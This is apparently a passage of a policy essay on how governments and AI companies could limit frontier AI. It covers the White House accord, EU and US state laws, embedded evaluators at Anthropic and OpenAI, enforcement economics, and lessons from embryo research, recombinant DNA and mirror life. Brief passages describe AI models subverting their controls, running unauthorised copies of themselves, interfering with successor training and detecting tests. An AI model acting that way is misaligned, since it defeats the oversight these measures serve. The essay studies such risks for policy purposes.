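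Anthropic's CEO proposed a plan with three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, while Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect the public from some misuse but leave companies' internal use unrestricted.

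Amodei thinks companies can also compete to be more careful. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise fits this account. But companies can copy an announcement more easily than a practice, and OpenAI's later arrangements with evaluators offered less than Altman had promised.

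On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
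- An independent outside auditor or evaluator
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord creates no new legal requirements. It also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The signatories agreed to meet to set standards and conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord is more useful than a pledge by one company because all six made the same promise and it covers training as well as release, but it doesn't limit what they may build or how fast.

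Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run, announced on 30 November, went further. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, no particular incident prompted it. Rojas also reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and related projects. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Earlier in November, however, Anthropic had released new versions of its leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

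The delay may do little to slow overall progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated its effect with a model of AI progress from his group, the AI Futures Project. The median result was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Any such model involves a lot of guesswork, but a delay of several weeks in one stage of work can clearly delay overall progress by much less.

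This record shows that companies will stop for a few weeks, especially after an incident in their own systems. None has kept a promise to stop for as long as necessary while its rivals continued. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

### What the law lets governments learn

An enforceable limit needs four things, each depending on the one before: knowledge of training runs and internal use, independent checking, legal power to stop the work, and penalties. The European Union and several American states have begun to provide the first.

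| Law | What developers must report | Power to stop a model | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
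| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | None comparable | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | None comparable | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, but the European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require access to the model, including its source code. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must also notify the Commission as soon as it knows a model will cross the threshold, so officials can learn about a large training run before it ends. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. The Commission has much less power over a model that an American company keeps for its own research.

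California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and those employees may be the best source of information about undisclosed training runs. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and officials have no independent record to compare them with.

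Federal rules are weaker. In June 2026, Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release if developers volunteer them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities.

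A regulator could also look for large runs by tracking the chips they use. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Sales records could show who owns enough chips for a large run, but finding out what the owner is doing with them requires inspecting the data center.

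### Checking from inside

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A model may do its worst damage during internal use, for instance by running unauthorised copies of itself or interfering with its successor's training. Risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone. Tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development.

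Even a close outside review has depended on what a company chose to provide. When METR reviewed a risk report Anthropic prepared in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, answered written questions and arranged interviews with key employees. An embedded evaluator can look for things the company did not think to offer.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR was the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's terms, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo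 researchers to assess AI safety*, are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
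| Publication | Anthropic has given up the right to block it | Apollo publishes its own conclusions |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Response to removals | METR can describe them and say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |

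Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

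Some of the terms limit what the public can learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. These terms are still better than those of the summer review by METR and Redwood, who could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their published summary.

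OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, because an evaluator who works at several companies could carry secrets from one to another. CNA reports that the companies worry about this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure workplace, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address the problem without restricting who may talk to whom.

The small number of evaluators is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time just reading. The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests.

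Money can compromise evaluators' independence too. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Financial auditing gives good reason to agree with them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

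Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station in large banks. The comparison is useful but less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the largest banks had resident examiners before the 2008 financial crisis. David Beim, who reviewed supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can issue orders, while METR and Apollo can publish warnings but can't give a company orders.

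A law could keep the useful parts of these pilots and fix their weakest parts. Every large developer would pay into a common fund, and a public agency would choose the evaluators, rotate them and decide disputes about removals. No evaluator would then need to please a particular company to keep its contract.

### Power to stop, and the cost of disobeying

If evaluators found that a training run was dangerous, the European Commission could eventually remove the resulting model from the European market, but it could not stop a run on computers in Texas. A company that valued the head start more than its European sales could finish the run and use the model internally.

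The US government has no general power to stop a training run on the grounds that it is too risky. Amodei's November proposal would create one, with a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because nobody yet has reliable ways to assess the risks. He still prefers a flawed public decision to letting each company weigh the danger of its own work against the profit.

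The burden of proof would matter a great deal because the company controls most of the evidence about its model. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, the company benefits whenever the evidence is incomplete. Requiring the company to show that the model is safe enough, as drug regulators do for new drugs, would give it a reason to let inspectors in, because missing evidence would count against it. This requirement would delay some harmless models, and an agency that feared blame might refuse too many. A short deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce both problems.

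Courts may act before Congress does. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. It can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a broken public pledge may have legal consequences if the agency can show that the promise mattered to customers. Such cases usually take years and concern past conduct, so a ruling on a 2026 attack may come too late to stop a training run in 2027.

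Penalties work only if breaking the rule costs more than it earns. Consider a company with revenue of $50 billion a year that could gain $500 million by skipping a required wait. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion. But a company also considers its chance of getting caught:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

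If the company has a 20% chance of being caught, the EU's maximum fine has an expected cost of $300 million, and the company still gains by breaking the rule. At 50%, the expected cost rises to $750 million, and the company does better to obey. More inspectors can therefore deter violations as effectively as a much larger fine. Neither would deter a company that expected its next model to transform the whole economy, because its expected gain would far exceed any ordinary fine. Regulators would need the power to stop that company's training run.

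Congress can consider Amodei's outline, the pause bill from Sanders and Casar, and three bills Amodei backs on AI chips and the equipment to make them: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a safety law, but a president who opposes a slowdown can veto it. A federal law could also weaken existing limits if it stopped states from enforcing their own rules.

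### Open models and other countries

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. With a three-month gap, a limit that made OpenAI restrict a hacking ability in January would protect the public only until about April, unless it also covered whoever published the next open model.

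A RAND analysis argues that regulation focused on the frontier misses risks from the millions of models and agents already in wide use. This is a strong objection to limits that apply only to a few named companies. It is a weaker objection to limits on training, because developing a very capable open-weight model also takes many chips, and a regulator can apply the limit before anyone publishes the model. The EU's strictest duties also cover open-weight models with systemic risk.

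The three-month gap might also widen if the frontier slowed. Developers of cheaper models often train them on answers from more capable ones, a method called distillation. If leading companies delayed their releases, as Musk suggested, followers would have less to copy. They would still catch up eventually, so a limit on the frontier gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems but can't permanently stop an ability from spreading.

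A purely American limit leaves China free to continue. Amodei says little about international coordination in his November essay, and Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees because he expects safety work to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If the lead were nine months, a waiting period that delayed American companies by two months would leave seven, while a five-year pause would last much longer than the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

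Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, giving the United States more room to slow down, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect the purpose of any limit. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

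The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House has encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't let either country check what the other is training, which a shared limit would require.

### When rivals agree to slow down

If governments won't act, companies might agree on a pace, but competition law may forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts treat an agreement among competitors simply to produce less as illegal without asking whether it did any good. A safety rationale doesn't automatically make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

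A European case is closer to AI. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The companies could lawfully cooperate on technology, but they had used that cooperation to avoid developing better emissions cleaning. But the Commission once allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient machines, because buyers and the environment would benefit.

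An agreement among AI companies to wait 90 days before using a new model might give them time to make AI safer, but it might also let them spend less on chips and charge more for existing models while calling this caution. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies can do a lot without that support. Each can slow down on its own, publish its safety methods and ask Congress for a law that binds everyone. Joint work on safety tests is usually lawful if it doesn't control prices or output. The clearest solution for an agreement on pace is a statute that sets the wait itself. The Defense Production Act is a narrower option. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, and the government used it this way for medical supplies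 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Competition law is therefore more of an obstacle to a private deal than to a public limit, and it usefully makes the companies explain their plan to someone else.

### Whether fewer developers are easier to supervise

Some people see an advantage in concentration, since an agency can watch three developers more closely than thirty. Agreement is also simpler, because three companies form only three pairs that have to trust each other, compared with 45 pairs among ten companies. If the only goal were to prevent one particular kind of training, having few developers would probably help.

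An agency needs to be able to punish the companies it watches. If only two can supply the models that hospitals, banks and the armed forces use, closing one for six months would harm the public and leave the other with a near-monopoly. The agency and both companies would know this. With ten suppliers, the agency could close one much more easily. Fewer developers would probably also explore fewer research directions, since companies tend to concentrate on a narrower range of topics than universities do.

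A government can keep the number of inspections manageable without protecting the leading companies. It can inspect every training run above a threshold, whoever carries it out, and leave smaller projects alone. If a new company starts doing runs above the threshold, the government will need more inspectors, which it could pay for with a fee on each of these large runs.

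## Revising limits, and what earlier limits on research show

A training threshold that suits this year's models may be pointless or far too loose in three years, so lawmakers who set one also need a rule for changing it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the difficulty of timing such changes in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Parliament could easily have restricted cars then, but it would have designed the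 restrictions to reduce dust.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He recommended decisions that people can correct because mistakes show up early and are easy to undo. Winter and Bullock reason similarly when they ask governments to build capacity before writing detailed rules, and Altman and Brockman want limits that evolve. But a limit can evolve because researchers have learned something or because a company has reached it, and which of these happens depends largely on the procedure for revising it.

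### Who can change a limit, and on what grounds

If Congress adopts a 90-day waiting period before a new model may help build the next, it also has to decide who may propose a different number. If only developers may, nearly every proposal will be for a shorter wait, so Congress might also accept proposals from evaluators and state governments. It could let an agency lengthen the wait for a few months on its own authority but require a vote to shorten it. Companies would then find it harder to gradually weaken the rule, but a needlessly strict rule would also last longer.

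Congress should say in advance what evidence would justify revising a limit. A company might cite a year without a serious accident, but that is weak evidence that it has become safer. If such accidents happen at random, once every five years on average, the chance of a year without one is e^(−0.2), or 82%, even if the company has improved nothing. The chance of three years without one is still 55%.

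The law also needs a default for when legislators can't agree. Suppose they review a limit every five years, pass a bill at only 40% of reviews, and make the right choice whenever they do. If the limit lapses unless they renew it, a limit that people still need has a 6% chance of surviving three reviews. If it stays unless they repeal it, a limit that nobody needs has a 22% chance of surviving three. France compromises between these defaults in its bioethics law, which stays in force but, under the 2021 version, requires Parliament to re-examine it within seven years. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next update might mean for research.

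Someone must also bear the burden of proof. Let p be the chance that lifting a limit is safe, B the benefit if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. Lifting the limit is worthwhile on average only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

If the possible harm equals the benefit, a 51% chance of safety is enough. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, the chance must exceed 90%, and if it is 99 times as large, the chance must exceed 99%. Evidence that makes safety 80% likely would therefore justify lifting a limit in the first case but not in the other two. Disputes about who has to prove what are mostly about how large the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. For the largest dangers from AI, nobody can check estimates of either the chance of safety or the size of the harm, so the formula shows what the disagreement is about but can't settle it.

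### Two ways that revision fails

Some limits are loosened whenever they start to bind. The United States has a legal limit on federal debt, and Congress has raised, suspended or redefined it more than 75 times since 1960. Each time the government approaches the limit, keeping it would cause an immediate crisis, while any harm from raising it would come later. A company approaching an AI threshold would be in a similar position, with billions of dollars already spent and rivals close behind. Companies have already relaxed or removed several of their own safety pledges. If a regulator lowered a log-perplexity limit of 0.70 by only 0.02 each time a developer reached it, the limit would be 0.62 after four changes. Regulators could at least avoid deciding when the pressure is greatest by reviewing the limit on fixed dates, against criteria chosen in advance.

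Other limits stay in force after the reason for them is gone. In the late 1970s, American regulations required an Ethics Advisory Board to approve any federally funded research on embryos outside the body. Kheriaty recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the board endorsed such research in principle in 1979, but its charter expired before it approved any projects. Nobody re-established the board, but its approval was still required, so a rule meant to ensure review blocked all federal funding for this research until Congress repealed it in 1993. Kheriaty opposes the research, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate how accidental the ban was. A conditional limit on AI could become a prohibition in the same way if the only approved evaluator closed and the law named no replacement.

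An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a limit will be reconsidered either. Since 1996, a clause in an annual spending bill has banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year. The largest change greatly loosened the limit without altering its wording. After scientists first derived stem cells from human embryos in 1998, the health department's general counsel decided that the clause allowed research on such cells as long as private or state money had paid for destroying the embryos.

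### The 14-day rule

A US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, a year after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act bars researchers from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a groove that forms as the embryo begins to organise its main layers of tissue, and it roughly marks the point after which the embryo can no longer split into twins.

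As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2025) explains in *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, the limit was meant to let some research proceed while recognising how strongly people disagreed about it. The committee did not claim that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. Warnock (2017) later gave a practical reason for counting days. If the law had referred only to a stage of development, a researcher accused of breaking it could have answered that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and every case would have needed experts. With a limit in days, "everyone can count up to 14", and inspectors can check the records. Warnock conceded that the number could have been slightly different.

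The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Researchers need a licence from the HFEA and must show that their work serves at least one of eight purposes, such as treating infertility, understanding miscarriage or developing contraception. Anyone who keeps an embryo beyond the limit faces up to ten years in prison. In late 2025, 18 projects held licences, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

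The rule excluded a narrow range of work and allowed a lot of other research. The council's review of British research since 1990 covered 121 studies that used donated embryos. Research on early embryos improved IVF, produced genetic tests that doctors can do before a pregnancy begins, and led to a technique for preventing inherited mitochondrial disease. By July 2025, eight children, apparently free of the disease, had been born in a trial of that technique.

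For its first 26 years, the 14-day rule stopped nobody, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. When Parliament adopted it, the practical maximum was five or six days. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reached 12 or 13 days and then stopped. The rule has held since it began to restrict research, although some researchers argue that it now hinders important discoveries. The Nuffield Council's review found no study that had gone past day 14 in any country where that might be legal, so technical difficulty may still be part of the reason nobody has gone further.

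Warnock believed scientists could learn a surprising amount from even two or three more days. But she wanted to keep the limit for the time being, and called this timidity political rather than scientific. Opponents had always warned of a slippery slope, and extending the limit soon after it began to restrict research would seem to prove them right. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, instead treats the rule as a fence where people pause, assess what they have learned and decide whether to go on. Both arguments are reasonable, but Warnock thought the public would trust a limit because it stayed the same, while Chan's argument implies that trust can also come from a careful process for changing it.

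Scientists loosened their own guidelines first. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its ban on growing human embryos past 14 days. According to *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public*, the society recommended allowing such research where local rules permit it, the public supports it and a specialised committee approves it. These guidelines cannot change British law. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reports that in 2024 the HFEA recommended changing that law to let researchers apply, case by case, to continue for up to 28 days. The HFEA acknowledged that the decision belonged to Parliament.

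The two sides also dispute the evidence on public opinion. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48% favoured a 28-day limit, 19% wanted to keep the current limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% didn't know. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, complains that the HFEA ignored overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. Such opposition would be consistent with the poll, because people with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation. The Nuffield Council has since held a Citizens' Summit with more than 100 participants broadly representative of the population. In December 2026, its *Public dialogue* page still presented the rule's future as an open question.

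In June 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords suggested that the law should allow the limit to be extended by statutory instrument, which is faster than passing a new Act, according to Westminster Brief's *Fertility Treatment Regulation*. That would help the law keep up with science, but the need for a full Act is probably one reason the limit has lasted.

On 10 November 2026, the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos solely for research but kept the 14-day limit on how long the embryos may live, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports. A legislature can evidently relax one limit and keep another. Opponents might reply that relaxing the first makes it more likely that the others will be relaxed later.

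A precise limit can lose part of its purpose without anyone breaking or amending it. Researchers can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble parts of an embryo. British law doesn't specifically cover these structures, so the 14-day limit doesn't apply to them. In 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed separate rules, including a ban on implanting them in a person or an animal. It advised against simply treating them as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation had effectively halted the research in Australia.

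### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues demonstrated a method that many laboratories could use to copy foreign DNA in bacteria.

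In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They also urged caution about inserting animal DNA, but proposed no limits on other work. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that scientists had observed the moratorium universally.

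The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

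In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American biomedical research, turned these conclusions into detailed guidelines for the institutions it funded. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment. A scientist who broke them could lose funding, as the gene therapy researcher Martin Cline did after treating two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. Companies didn't have to follow the guidelines, though many said they would. Some cities added their own rules. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard while a panel of residents studied the subject. The panel recommended letting the experiments proceed with extra safeguards.

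NIH could revise the guidelines without an act of Congress, and it soon had new evidence. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic pathogen through such experiments. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice hardly ever became infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. It kept the guidelines, however, and in 2024 added provisions on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

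This is the clearest of the three cases of people revising a limit because of what they had learned. The limit had excluded a few experiments and permitted many others under graded precautions, and some of the permitted work produced the evidence for relaxing it. But commercial pressure was also growing. Boyer had cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later bacteria were making human insulin. Nobody can cleanly separate the influence of the mouse experiments from that of commercial pressure. The organisers of Asilomar had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the meeting settled a narrower question than the public might have asked.

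### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mainly left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, predators and viruses might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems unchecked.

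In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be exceptionally dangerous. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. No such organism exists, and they estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded making one as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

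The scientists' proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build a mirror organism, even one designed to be unable to survive outside the laboratory. It still allows research on individual mirror molecules, which could make drugs last longer because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists did not set up a group to judge whether new evidence was compelling enough. They asked funders not to pay for work aimed at mirror life, so enforcement has depended mostly on funders so far.

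RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear, because once someone had made a viable mirror organism, the knowledge could spread quickly and containment might be impossible. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that RAND's researchers also expect few reliable warning signs. This is the most severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, because the experiment that revealed the effects could also make them irreversible. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke a race.

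American policy has begun to cover such dangers in general terms. In July 2026, the US government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports. The ban can apply to any biological agent that might become better at, for example, evading immunity or detection, if the consequences for society could be serious. A mirror bacterium could fit that description. The policy replaced one from 2024 that relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Unlike a list, a test based on risk can cover an organism that nobody has thought of, but it is harder to apply because officials have to judge each case. Since the main sanction is the loss of federal funding, the policy does little to restrain private laboratories that receive none.

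The limit clearly rules out making a complete mirror cell, but researchers disagree about whether it should also cover mirror ribosomes, the machinery a cell would need to make mirror proteins. Mirror ribosomes could make useful drugs cheaper to produce, but they would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. If researchers stopped only before the last step, anyone willing to ignore the limit would have little left to do. The limit has held so far, but like the 14-day rule before 2016, it has not yet prevented anything that someone was able to do.

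### Comparison with frontier AI

| | 14-day rule | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 18 licensed projects in Britain | Few laboratories in 1974, many by 1980 | Few able to attempt it | A few companies, with others following |
| Visibility of violations | Low from outside, but inspectors check records | Low, except through publication | Uncertain; a long project, but with widely available materials | Large training runs partly visible; internal use mostly hidden |
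| Commercial stakes | Modest | Small in 1974, large by 1980 | Low for organisms, higher for molecules | Very high already |
| International rivalry | Limited | Limited | Limited so far; RAND fears a race | Intense between the United States and China |
| Clarity of the line | High | Moderate, with graded risks | High for a whole cell, disputed for earlier steps | High for compute or days, low for "superintelligence" |

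Warnock's argument for a number that anyone can count supports waiting periods and compute thresholds over bans on systems that nobody can define. But a compute threshold can't keep the same number for decades, as the embryo rule could. Developers can train a more capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP every year, whereas an embryo on day 14 is at about the same stage in 2026 as it was in 1984.

The 14-day rule and the mirror life proposal also suggest setting a limit before anyone can cross it. Researchers had no unfinished project to defend in 1990, and few have one in mirror biology today. It is too late to do this for much of AI, because companies already sell general agents and use them in research. It may still be possible for full recursive self-improvement, although OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to get closer to that soon.

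Research done within the limits on recombinant DNA supplied evidence for revising them. AI developers could study weaker models in the same way before anyone trains stronger ones. However, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, unlike the bacteria in the polyoma experiment. That experiment also tested a danger from a known strain with stable properties. A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so reassuring results from one generation are weaker evidence about the next.

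NIH enforced its limits mainly by threatening to withdraw grants, which was usually enough because university biologists needed the money. This method works poorly on frontier AI companies, which pay for their own research from revenue and investment, so a government needs legal power over them. Publication also helped enforcement in biology, because a biologist gained little from an unpublished discovery, whereas an AI company can profit from keeping one secret.

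All three limits also had the advantage of permitting much of the valuable work. Biologists could make insulin without the most dangerous experiments, and chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria. Supporters of narrow tools hope the same is true of AI, but companies expect some of their largest profits from general agents and automated research, which are much closer to what the proposed limits would prohibit.

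Restraint is also harder than these three fairly successful cases may suggest. In 2015, scientists at an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make heritable changes in people before its safety was clear and society broadly agreed. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court later sent him to prison, but his profession's consensus had not stopped him. Punishment afterwards is not enough where a single violation could be catastrophic, as RAND fears with mirror life.

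AI develops faster than the fields in all of these cases. Britain's embryo limit began to constrain research ten years ago, and the country is still discussing whether to change it. In ten years, a company that took 120 days to build each model and then waited 90 days before starting the next would produce about 17 generations. A legislature could still reserve the largest changes for itself, as Parliament does, but an agency would need the power to adjust the numerical limits within weeks, inside bounds that the legislature had set.
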